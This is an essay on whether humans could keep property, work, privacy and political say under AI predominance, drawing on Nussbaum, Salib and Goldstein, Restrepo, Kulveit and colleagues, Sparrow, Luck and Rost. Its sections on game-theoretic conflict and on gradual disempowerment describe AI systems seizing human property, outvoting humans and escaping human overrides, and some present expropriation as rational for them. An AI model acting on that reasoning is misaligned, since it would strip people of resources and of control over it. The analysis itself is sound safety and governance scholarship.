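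Nussbaum's list gives another reason for doubt. Play is one of ten items, and a population that happily plays chess but has no vote is below the threshold on item 10, regardless of how much it plays. Danaher could accept this, since his utopia has room for friendship and needn't abolish voting. But then games solve only the problem of what to do with free time, and leave open who runs the utopia and who could close it down.

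Nick Bostrom considers purpose in more detail in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world that has solved its practical and political problems, where technology makes even much of leisure look pointless. Exercise seems unnecessary if a pill works better, and so does shopping if an AI system knows what you will like. People could give themselves artificial purposes, as game players do. But Bostrom also points to purposes other people give us, which no machine can take over. If a dying man wants his daughter to sing at his funeral, a recording of a better singer won't do. Traditions work in a similar way, because a community may care that its own members keep them up.

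These purposes seem sturdier than a game's, since failure would let down somebody besides the player. They also suggest that a preserved humanity would do well to keep some things that really depend on it. People usually look to paid work for this, but other species are another possibility. A beekeeper who forgets to feed her hives in a hard winter loses the bees, and she can't start over as she could in a game. AI systems could save the hives every time. For her responsibility to be real, they would have to leave some of the bees to her and let her fail, which might be worse for the bees.

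## Property, work and privacy

A beekeeper can be responsible for her hives only if nobody may take them away at will. Nussbaum includes this protection in the material half of item 10, which has four clauses: holding property on equal terms with others, seeking work on equal terms, working as a human being among fellow workers who recognise one another, and freedom from unwarranted search and seizure. AI systems could give people any amount of land, goods and money without meeting any of the four.

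### A right and an allowance

Suppose two sisters, Ana and Ines, live in identical houses and each receives 1,000 a month. Ana owns her house and the shares that pay her income, while AI systems lend Ines her house and send her the money. In an ordinary month a visitor couldn't tell the difference, but only Ana can sell her house, leave it to a nephew, or borrow against it to open a bakery. If AI systems want to run a cable through Ana's garden, they have to ask, and she can refuse or name a price, whereas they only have to tell Ines if they want hers.

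An allowance lets a person use something, while a right also gives her a say over what others may do with it, and someone must answer to her if they ignore her say. Even unlimited goods therefore can't satisfy this clause, and Ines would still own nothing if AI systems doubled her allowance every year.

Ownership also depends on other rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that property and contracts mean little to people who can't sue anyone who injures them, because an offer to buy then resembles a threat. It cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which made its victims surrender all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Creditors couldn't recover loans from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants. Ana's ownership would be similarly weak if AI systems could lock her up until she agreed to sell.

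Ana's shares might be weaker still. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies that humans own and AI systems run, so that the law can hold someone responsible for what the AI systems do. They expect each company's goals to generally come to match those of its AI managers. Human courts could make these managers pay the company's owners, but under AI predominance, Ana would get her dividend only if the managers, or the AI systems above them, chose to send it, so her shares might work much like her sister's allowance.

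### Why AI systems might respect human property

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from the opposite balance of power, in which humans make the law and AI systems have no rights. Humans can switch off an AI system whose goals they dislike, so each side has a reason to attack first. In an illustrative model, if only one side attacks, it gets a payoff of 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

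Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Humans could then trade computing power for vaccines, for example, in deals small enough for courts to enforce. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to uphold each other's rights.

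This requires more patience than they suggest. They say that parties who value later gains less will generally just need more deals. But if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even endless trading adds up to only 3,000, which is less than a side would gain by attacking. They acknowledge that the model also has a second stable outcome, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

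They also concede that the argument fails once humans have nothing to offer. AI systems might buy land or minerals from humans, but only until they have bought what they want. After that, AI systems do best by seizing whatever humans have left, unless human labour is worth something to them.

Fear of a destructive war could protect some human property, though not much. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. If AI systems were instead 99 percent sure to win and the war would destroy only 1 percent, they could expect about 98 percent from fighting and would leave humans at most about 2 percent to avoid it.

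Salib and Goldstein note that immigrants and foreign companies in the United States often have secure property and contracts but no vote. Few governments tax such groups into ruin, because they would lose what the groups produce. This is a fairly encouraging precedent for a guaranteed endowment, but the protection again depends on being productive. Retired foreigners might be a closer comparison, except that they spend money locally and can appeal to their home governments.

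In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi offers a reason for AI systems to respect human property that doesn't depend on humans being useful. He argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears they may be next once it becomes normal. Filan (2026) discusses a difficult case with him in the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. British settlers in Tasmania took the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians but continued to respect one another's titles, since everyone could see who belonged to which group. AI systems could just as easily respect one another's property but not that of humans. Older AI systems would have more reason to respect human property if they expected newer ones to treat them as they had treated humans.

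### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

In *ai rights for human safety*, an online discussion of the article, a reader asks whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. They could come to own nearly everything without taking anything from anyone. Suppose humans own 1 percent of all capital and AI systems own the rest. Both earn 30 percent a year, but humans spend part of their return on living expenses, so their capital grows by only 25 percent.

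| Years | Human capital | AI capital | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 25 | 265 | 70,000 | 0.38% |
| 50 | 70,000 | 49 million | 0.14% |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 25 trillion | 0.02% |

After 50 years, humans are about 70,000 times richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen to about a seventh of its original size. Such growth is unlikely to last a century, but the human share falls at any growth rate if humans save a smaller part of their income than AI systems do.

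A shrinking share doesn't breach Nussbaum's threshold on its own, since only the property rights have to be equal. People would be immensely rich in anything AI systems could make more of, such as medicine or pianos. They would be poorer in things with a fixed supply. If the price of land rose as fast as AI capital, a fortune that could once have bought seven fields would buy only one after 50 years. (Humans would also lose whatever political influence they had because others needed their money or work.)

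Owning fields would be safer than owning the money to buy them, but a tax could undo that protection. Suppose Ana starts with a house worth 300,000 and the same amount in savings. After 50 years, the house is worth about 150 billion and her savings about 21 billion. A tax of 1 percent of the house's value would then cost her 1.5 billion a year, or 7 percent of her savings, and the bill would grow faster than the savings. AI systems could use such a tax to force her to sell without violating her legal title.

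### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who own little would have to live on wages or support from others. Economists often answer the fear of a world without jobs by appealing to comparative advantage, which means giving up less than others would to do the same task. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but would give up $500 of legal work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Betty is slower.

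AI systems could copy themselves instead of running out of time, so what they would pay for human work depends on which resource they are short of. Suppose an AI system needs someone to look after its computers, and a robot could do an hour of the work with half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If electricity is all the AI system is short of, it will pay a human worker at most half a kilowatt-hour for the same hour. Comparative advantage still holds, but she can't live on the wage, because she earns at most 4 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day and the average person today uses about 55 a day.

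If the AI system is short of chips instead, she could do very well. If running the robot for an hour ties up chips that could otherwise earn the system the equivalent of 100 kilowatt-hours, the system would gain by giving her 50 to do the work. Salib and Goldstein think trade could make humans immensely wealthy, but also that AI systems short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over power production and let humans "starve in the dark."

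Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job either, because hiring someone has costs beyond the wage. An AI system would have to explain the task to a human, wait for her to finish, and check the result. If those steps cost more than her work saved, no wage would be low enough to get her hired.

### Wages when AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live music is probably supplementary. He concludes that computers will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and that some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

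Restrepo explains why AI systems wouldn't specialise in some bottlenecks and leave others to humans. If only humans grew food, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else multiplied. Food would become so valuable that AI systems would start growing it too.

At that point, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is all the computing power in the economy. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work. A worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her, so wages don't fall to zero. But labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. If Q is 99 times H, workers get 1 percent. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. With 8 billion people, labour's share would then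 be less than one part in 10²⁶.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument holds only if the zone can get land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that it would have to compete with the AI economy for them, but he expects AI to increase the supply. He adds that even if wages fell, wages and income from land together would rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor." A preserved humanity might not own them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that when production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages always end up falling to the return on capital.

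Other economists expect people to remain more important than Restrepo predicts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to him that humans will be missed, because AI systems that nobody checks can produce work that looks useful but does damage. People will therefore have to decide what AI should aim for, verify the results and accept liability for them. That seems plausible while AI systems answer to humans. Under AI predominance, the systems would set their own aims and could check one another, so they would need human inspectors only if they cared what humans thought of the result.

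*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the fact that machines need far more computing power for physical tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, than for mathematics. If some essential physical task can never be automated, labour keeps a fixed share of income, which is half in Bara's example. But if physical work can be automated and just takes a lot of computing power, labour's share eventually falls to zero. With computing power growing by 22 percent a year, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. If computing power doubled every year, they would take over both within about 27 years. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income could also survive near-full automation if machines made the little remaining human work productive enough to offset the loss of the rest.

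Forecasts are uncertain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports Barnett's estimate of a 33 percent chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 percent chance within a century.

Evidence from 2026 can't settle the matter, because it comes from economies in which people still do most of the work. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that workers' share of national income is falling in industrialised countries. It estimates that further automation would lower that share again but raise average wages, though wages in some sectors might fall. So far, a shrinking share doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), falling wages slow automation by making people cheaper to employ, but firms still automate too much, because the workers they lay off have less to spend. Companies that sold mainly to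 AI systems would lose little from that drop in spending.

A preserved humanity would therefore be unwise to rely on wages. If people own enough land and capital, they can live well with low wages or none.

### The right to seek work, and work worth having

Nussbaum's wording protects the right to *seek* employment on an equal basis but doesn't promise anyone a job. AI systems could formally comply with it by opening every post to humans and never hiring one. For instance, they could require surgeons to make fewer than one serious mistake in a million operations. The rule would apply equally to everyone, but no human would meet it. Patients would probably welcome the rule, but if every job had one like it, nobody would have a real opportunity to work.

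People could still hire one another. Salib and Goldstein expect a human economy to continue alongside the AI one if AI systems' time is too expensive for humans to buy. Restrepo thinks hospitality and live performance might stay in human hands, although he doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system were much better. A town could also decide to have human teachers and pay them from its common income, which would require only that AI systems allow it.

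The clause on practical reason and mutual recognition concerns what the work is like. A woman who looks after an AI system's computers might be well paid, but she has very little use for her own judgement if a voice in her headset tells her which cable to pull and when. If she works alone, she also has no fellow workers to recognise her. By contrast, six friends who run a café at a loss can plan the menu, argue about it and rely on each other to turn up. A preserved humanity with an income from property could cover the losses of many such cafés.

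Restrepo ends by saying that work has given people a sense that others would miss them. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, "we would not be missed." That is true of the economy as a whole, though if one of the café's six owners didn't come in on Saturday morning, the other five would miss them.

### Marienthal

The classic study of a community without work is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile factory had shut down by early 1930, leaving most of its 478 families without work. The researchers visited homes, asked people to write down how they spent their days, and collected records from the library and local clubs.

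The men had far more free time than before and did less with it. Many had trouble saying what they had done all day apart from getting up, eating and going to bed, and most no longer carried a watch. Villagers borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Political parties and most clubs lost members. Women's days stayed more structured because they still had households to run, though many of them missed the factory too.

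The villagers' apathy may not have come from unemployment alone, because they were also very poor. Benefits were small and could run out, and people could lose them by taking casual work. The researchers sorted families by how they were coping. Those they called unbroken had an average income of 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while those they called apathetic had 19. Perhaps hunger and worn-out shoes caused most of the apathy. The villagers also lived in a country where other people still had jobs, so they had more reason to feel ashamed than people would in a world where hardly anyone worked.

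The study therefore can't show what would happen to a well-funded population, but it gives reason to doubt that free time and free books are enough to keep people active. The women's experience suggests that doing something others depend on matters at least as much as a wage, though some of them still wanted to get out of the house.

### Searches for the sake of safety

Freedom from unwarranted search depends on what AI systems agree not to look at. Locks and curtains keep out neighbours, but they don't stop an AI provider from observing a household when it supplies the electricity, drives the cars and can tell from the waste water what people ate.

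AI systems could have good reasons to monitor people. A person with a small laboratory might be able to make a virus that would kill millions, and AI systems could prevent this only by finding out in time. They might also want to know whether people were planning to sabotage their power stations or building a rival AI system. Medical monitoring is easier to justify, because a woman who wants her illnesses treated early can agree to it and later switch it off. Safety monitoring would not work on those terms, because the people it is meant to catch could switch it off too.

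Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems comprehensive privacy, because an AI system could use it to develop dangerous abilities unseen, and because wars often start when the two sides misjudge each other's strength. If AI systems became predominant, they could make the same argument against human privacy, though it would be weaker because humans would have much less strength to hide. Humans also plainly value privacy for its own sake, while Salib and Goldstein point out that denying it to AI systems may do them no harm if they don't value it that way.

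The word "unwarranted" allows for some searches. A warrant normally names a place and a reason, and a judge who isn't involved in the search can refuse to issue it. Constant monitoring of everyone meets neither condition. If the AI systems doing the searching also appoint the judges, requiring a warrant may provide little independent check on them.

A narrow alarm would intrude much less. People accept smoke detectors in their bedrooms because they detect only smoke. AI systems could check DNA orders against a list of dangerous viruses and record only the matches. But even a very accurate alarm would be wrong about many people. Suppose 800 people in a population of 8 billion are planning an attack, and an alarm flags 99 percent of them and one in 10,000 innocent people. It would flag 792 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every attacker. Someone independent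 would need to review each case before a robot entered the person's home.

Under AI predominance, letters that only machines read would still be exposed, because whoever holds power would also own the machines. People mostly fear being seen by other people, but a man who complains to his sister about the AI systems has more to lose if those systems read his letter than if his neighbour does.

Equal terms would also require that humans and AI systems be able to inspect each other. If AI systems may inspect every home while humans may not enter a data centre, humans have equal privacy only among themselves. AI systems could open their records to human inspectors, but the inspectors would probably need help from other AI systems to understand them. People could keep a good deal of privacy if the alarms were narrow, human inspectors could examine them, and a court could punish their misuse, but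 the AI systems would still have to let the inspectors in and obey the court.

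## Political participation under more powerful AI systems

The political half of item 10 is about who controls political institutions, such as a court that could punish the misuse of surveillance. Nussbaum wants people to be able to "participate effectively" in the political choices that govern their lives. AI systems could hold an election every month and count every ballot correctly, but people would not be participating effectively if the systems then carried on with what they had already planned.

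A vote is a formal share in making a decision, influence is a real chance of changing what happens, and the power to contest is the ability to challenge a decision and get it reversed. People often have one without the others. An Australian living in Berlin can't vote in German elections, but she can challenge a tax decision in court and win. A large carmaker can't vote either, but it can influence policy through its access to ministers. A voter whose party has lost every election for fifty years has an equal vote but hardly any influence.

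AI systems could let humans vote while giving up almost nothing. They would give up more by granting humans influence, because they would sometimes have to do what humans wanted instead of what they preferred. The same is true of letting humans contest their decisions, because the systems would sometimes lose the case.

### Why governments answer to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because voters can dismiss them and partly because governments need people. They think this need may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because it has existed in every society.

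1. A government needs its citizens to work, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers, police and officials.
2. Citizens can withhold all this, or do it badly, so governments have had reason to give them schools, legal rights and a say.
3. AI systems learn to do the work. Governments adopt them because they are cheaper and more obedient than officials, and because rival countries are doing the same.
4. Citizens then have little left to withhold, and the government loses less by ignoring them.
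5. Elections may continue, but less and less depends on the result.

Even dictators have needed people to do skilled work and enforce their orders. Kulveit and colleagues say that the need for an educated workforce and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. A ruler who orders the police to fire on a crowd also depends on their obedience, and officers with relatives in the crowd may refuse. Automated police would not have that reason to refuse, and AI surveillance might let the government stop the protest before anyone gathered.

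The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Because it hardly needs to tax its citizens, they tend to engage less in politics, and it can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

People could lose control of political decisions without anyone plotting against them. Politicians might first ask AI systems how to word a bill, then which bills to pass, and eventually what the existing law says. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live under an efficient government with little crime and still vote, but neither they nor their politicians really make the important decisions. In the worse one, the government treats human involvement as a security risk, and the law becomes too complex for anyone to follow without an AI system.

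### Whether people could keep their say anyway

Norway does not fit this argument well. It has drawn a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas for decades and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Pensioners do not fit the argument well either. Most no longer work and none will fight, but governments try to win their support because they vote.

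But Norway's ministers, judges and soldiers are all people who live among other Norwegians, and pensioners have children who work, so neither case shows what a government would do if it needed nobody.

Another objection is that different parts of society would keep one another in check. Voters could, for example, use the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also influence the state and voters. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes. Sharing out the money would also solve an economic problem but worsen the political one, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them for taxes.

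Well-designed AI systems might also look after people whether or not the state needed them, but Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough to ensure this. A police robot that always obeys the interior ministry works as intended, yet it replaces the officer who would have refused to shoot. This objection is stronger against AI systems that merely follow orders than against systems that would refuse unlawful ones, as that officer would. Citizens would then depend on AI systems to refuse such orders, as they already depend on the police to do.

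The argument rests on history and incentives, and nobody can yet say how far or how fast the process would go. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking it through measures such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI systems in courts and security forces. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think rules that require human oversight or limit what AI systems may own would mostly delay the process, because a country that gave up the benefits of AI might fall behind countries that kept them.

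A preserved humanity would live alongside AI systems that held most of the power and no longer depended on people for anything. People would have a political say only if giving them one was among the systems' goals, or if people had kept some power over the systems.

### Eight billion humans and a trillion AI voters

Suppose AI systems wanted to share power and gave every human and every AI system an equal vote. If there were 8 billion humans and a trillion AI voters, humans would hold about 0.8 percent of the votes.

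Humans' influence would depend on how the AI systems voted. If the trillion AI votes split 51 to 49, the larger side would lead by 20 billion, and humans could not change the result even if all 8 billion agreed. A unanimous humanity would decide the outcome only if the AI vote were closer than 50.4 to 49.6. But if each AI system voted independently, as if by tossing a coin, one side would typically lead by only about a million AI votes. A 51 to 49 split among humans would give one side a lead of 160 million, so humans would decide practically every election with less than 1 percent of the votes.

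AI systems would be very unlikely to vote independently of one another. Copies of the same system would tend to agree, and most AI systems might have the same interest on questions such as who gets the electricity. Humans would have the least influence on the questions where their interests differed from those of AI systems in general.

Such a majority could also appear quickly. An AI population as large as humanity would pass a trillion in seven years if it doubled every year. A human population growing by 1 percent a year would need nearly 490 years to grow as much.

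Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what happens if AI systems have moral claims as strong as those of humans and can multiply until they outnumber humans. Ordinary democratic principles would entitle the new majority to political control, including over property law and welfare payments. An equal basic income for everyone might then fall to what it costs to run a digital mind, which could be too little to feed a human.

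"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise on resources. If digital minds got 99.99 percent of everything and humans got 0.01 percent, digital minds would lose almost nothing, while humans could still be very rich because the total would be so large. The same compromise would not work for votes, because 0.01 percent of the votes would give humans very little influence however large the electorate became.

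### Who counts as one voter

Shulman and Bostrom compare AI systems with people who could duplicate themselves. If humans could do this, whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" would win every election, and countries would surely change their constitutions to prevent it. They might make anyone who created duplicates share a single vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such a rule would be fair to such humans, a similar rule may be fair to AI systems.

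| Voting rule | Human votes | AI votes | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each human and each AI copy | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8% |
| Equal weight for humans as a group and AI systems as a group | Half the total | Half the total | 50% |
| Copies share one vote, with 1,000 original AI systems | 8 billion | 1,000 | More than 99.9999% |

The choice of voting rule therefore almost settles the outcome before anyone votes. If AI systems deserve votes at all, each rule also treats someone badly. Under the rule that gives the two groups equal weight, one human vote would count as much as 125 AI votes. If giving a woman half a vote insults her, giving an AI system 1/125 of a vote presumably insults it too, if it is owed a whole one. Nussbaum requires political rights to be both equal and effective, and humans who shared an electorate with a trillion AI systems might have to choose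 between the two. Someone who thinks AI systems are equipment can avoid this choice by giving them no votes.

The rule for copies is fairer than it looks, because it would apply to anyone who could make copies. But it requires a definition of a copy. Identical twins each get a vote, and an AI system that was copied from another ten years ago and has worked in a hospital ever since may also have become a different individual. An owner could also retrain a copy slightly and call it new. Under AI predominance, AI systems would keep the register of voters as well. A commenter on *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a forum discussion about societies of human minds copied into software, says that if every copy had a vote, the law would have to restrict copying severely. One alternative the commenter foresees is a huge majority of copies who can't vote.

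Shulman and Bostrom also propose creating a majority of digital minds that want to uphold protections for humans and will design their successors to want the same. They ask whether it would be wrong to build minds to consent to an arrangement, and note that people are more uneasy about genetically engineering children's dispositions than about teaching them values. If it worked, this plan might protect human interests better than any voting rule. It would not give humans more influence, since their safety would depend on other voters' attitudes toward them. People would also have to carry it out while they still decided how to build AI systems.

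### Vetoes, reserved seats and human-only matters

A human veto works however many AI voters there are, but it can only block changes. Humans could veto a new dam but could not use the veto to make AI systems clean up a river. If the law already favoured AI systems, they could leave it unchanged.

People would also have to know what they were vetoing. If AI systems passed 50,000 measures a day and an assembly of 500 humans split the reading, each member would have less than five minutes per measure in an eight-hour day. The members would need AI systems to tell them which measures mattered. A veto over a short list of subjects, such as the food supply and the human courts, would be much more useful than a veto over everything.

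*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a weak veto in the European Union. National parliaments can object to a draft EU law if they think countries should deal with the matter themselves. If objections carrying a third of the parliaments' votes arrive within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the draft, but it may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because national governments didn't support the law. Similarly, a human veto that depended on AI systems to honour it might well appear to work while the systems had other reasons to comply, then fail when humans objected to something the systems had strong reasons to pursue.

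Reserved seats guarantee humans a hearing, but they give humans the most power when AI systems disagree among themselves, as with the trillion voters. Suppose humans hold 30 of 100 seats in a parliament and two AI parties hold 40 and 30. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so humans are as powerful as either AI party. They could trade their support on a question they don't care about for something they do. If the AI parties always vote together against them, however, humans lose every vote by 70 to 30.

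Humans might do better with a list of matters that only they decide. People in a town of 5,000 could vote on their own school and football pitch, and each would have far more influence over the result than a voter in a world election. AI systems would have little reason to interfere. But it would be hard to keep this list from shrinking. Rost identifies three ways a more capable authority would take over. Local legislatures might hand it one task after another because it does them better. In a pandemic or a financial crash, it might exceed its powers, succeed, and get approval afterwards. And because few matters have clear boundaries, an AI system that ran the water supply could find good reasons to run farming too.

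People would have voted for many of these transfers of tasks to AI. Rost argues that communities may prefer to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better, and that showing greater skill does not refute that preference. A constitution could make such transfers slow and difficult, and require a second vote on each one after ten years. But if no person had run a water system in those ten years, voters might not have a real choice about taking it back.

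### Voting on someone else's behalf

Nussbaum's proposal for surrogate voting could serve as a precedent for AI systems that offered to vote for everyone. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), she argues that people with such disabilities should have genuinely equal political and civil rights. Many of them can vote if someone reads them the ballot, or can tell a guardian whom they prefer. The hardest case is someone who can't form a view about candidates at all. Nussbaum would let that person's guardian vote for her and in her interests, as guardians already manage her property. According to *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a blog post on Crooked Timber, Nussbaum's reason is that people without such a guardian would lose an important feature of citizenship. The post accepts her proposal but notes that many people don't.

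In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, the philosophers Wasserman and McMahan argue that a guardian who votes on behalf of someone who lacks practical reason doesn't enable her to participate in politics. Casting a vote means making a decision, and she has made none, so the vote is the guardian's rather than hers, though it may protect her interests. They also point out that nobody votes on behalf of 12-year-olds, who understand far more than she does, and that we don't think this insults children.

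Nussbaum answers that any reason for excluding these people would also exclude voters who know nothing about the candidates or vote as they are told. Wasserman and McMahan reply that ignorant voters are still able to vote, even if they do it badly, while a person in the hardest case is not. They add that a citizen has the right to vote badly, but a guardian who must serve her interests could not responsibly cast a bad vote for her.

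They seem right that the guardian's vote doesn't make her a participant. It may still be worth having, because it would give politicians some reason to care about people in institutions. But ordinary adults would only lose by having a surrogate. An AI system might predict a woman's vote with 99 percent accuracy and save her the trip to the polling station, but she could then no longer vote differently from its prediction. If one AI provider cast 8 billion such votes, it would in effect decide the whole human vote.

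Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI delegates to argue for people's interests and keep up with other AI systems on their behalf. Such a delegate resembles a lawyer more than a guardian, because it leaves the decision with its client as long as she can give it instructions, check what it did and dismiss it. It could make human participation much more effective, especially in dealing with the 50,000 measures a day. But the delegate must not be loyal to the AI systems it is arguing against.

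### Sparrow on friendly rulers

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were very kind. He builds on Pettit's theory of domination. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disagrees with Sparrow but sets out his argument in numbered premises, which come to roughly this:

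1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
3. Anyone who can interfere in people's choices without their control dominates them, even if he never does it.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices without their control.
5. So people should not want such an AI to exist.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. On Pettit's account, interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to consider people's interests as those people see them. A decent government interferes constantly, through taxes and speed limits, but citizens can challenge what it does and vote it out. A benevolent dictator may govern better, but his subjects, like those of Pettit's oil-rich ruler, depend on his favour. Sparrow makes the same point about pets, which remain pets however kind their owners are.

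He considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. This would be an improvement, but he thinks a ruler must be "hostage to reason", meaning that it must give reasons people can accept and that people must be able to stop it when they don't accept them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI, so it could stop asking people what they want at any time.

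Designers might instead build the AI so that it never wants to harm people. Sparrow replies that such an AI could still harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI incapable of acting against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts anyone could build one. Trying might also be dangerous, because the designers would have to fix its idea of human interests permanently, and they might get it wrong.

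Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. A cleaner and a banker can do this if neither is in the other's power. Sparrow thinks humans would fail the test with a superintelligent AI because they would have good reason to please it, as dogs please the people who feed them. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

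Sparrow's standard may be too strict about what counts as the ability to interfere. Ten neighbours acting together could drag another neighbour out of her house, and the police might arrive too late, but it would be odd to call her unfree for that reason. She is protected because the ten would have to agree first, and most of them wouldn't want to. If their unwillingness counts for something, Sparrow needs to explain why an AI's unwillingness counts for nothing. His best answer is probably that each neighbour has to worry about the others, while the AI doesn't have to worry about anyone.

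### Luck on God and the right amount of freedom

Luck replaces "a friendly superintelligent AI" with "God" in Sparrow's argument and finds that it works just as well. God's benevolence wouldn't remove his domination. He might listen to prayers, but nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Nor does it help that he can't want to do evil, since the safely designed AI couldn't either. So if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who hopes that he does, whether or not they believe it, must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

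Luck rejects the first because he thinks people should want the best amount of freedom, which may be less than the greatest amount. He imagines a future in which technology has made humans decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them go ahead, while an AI that could do so when it was right would stop them. The second future is clearly better, though humans in it are less free.

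Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that removing their power entirely would deprive children of the care and closeness they need. Luck uses this example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to suggest that adults are like children.

The comparison with God is weaker than it first appears, because the God in Luck's argument is good by definition, whereas people would have to judge an AI system's goodness from its behaviour, which the system could control. People also decide whether to build AI systems, but not whether God exists. Someone might be glad to live under a perfect ruler and still think it reckless to build a ruler that might not be good.

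The example of the aliens shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but not that this power must be beyond all control. A constitutional court can strike down a popular law, and voters can overrule it by changing the constitution, but only slowly and with a large majority. The delay is often long enough for people to change their minds. Luck could reply that a humanity determined to attack would use the delay to get rid of the court. That is possible, but rulers whom nobody could remove have also started wars.

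Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Luck agrees that a friendly AI would reduce human freedom, and he is not confident that a real one would be the right kind of ruler. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. They disagree about whether the loss of freedom could be worth it. On Nussbaum's view, it would still be a loss even if it were worth it. People who gave up self-government to end disease might have chosen well, but they would still be unable to participate effectively in the decisions that governed them.

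### Whether limits on AI power would help

People could try to limit an AI's power. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI that governs only one subject, such as checking that countries keep their treaties, while human governments control everything else. They can override the AI, suspend or dissolve its role, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job. This scenario is far more favourable to humans than AI predominance.

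He then applies six conditions from political theory and AI safety research. An arrangement that fails any one of them is inadequate.

| Condition | What it requires | What Rost thinks might fix the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow and accept the reasons for decisions | A new political theory |
| Accountability | People can see what the AI did, make it answer and penalise it | Technical progress |
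| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its use of power | A new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if the AI fails | Better institutions |

Even this modest arrangement fails to secure non-domination. A constitutional override helps only if people can use it against an AI that is better than they are at everything relevant, including avoiding overrides. Rost would therefore agree with Sparrow that written limits are not enough.

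Rost's more original point is that human institutions usually have several safeguards that fail separately. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else next time. With a superintelligent AI, all the safeguards depend on people's ability to judge what it is doing, so they would fail together.

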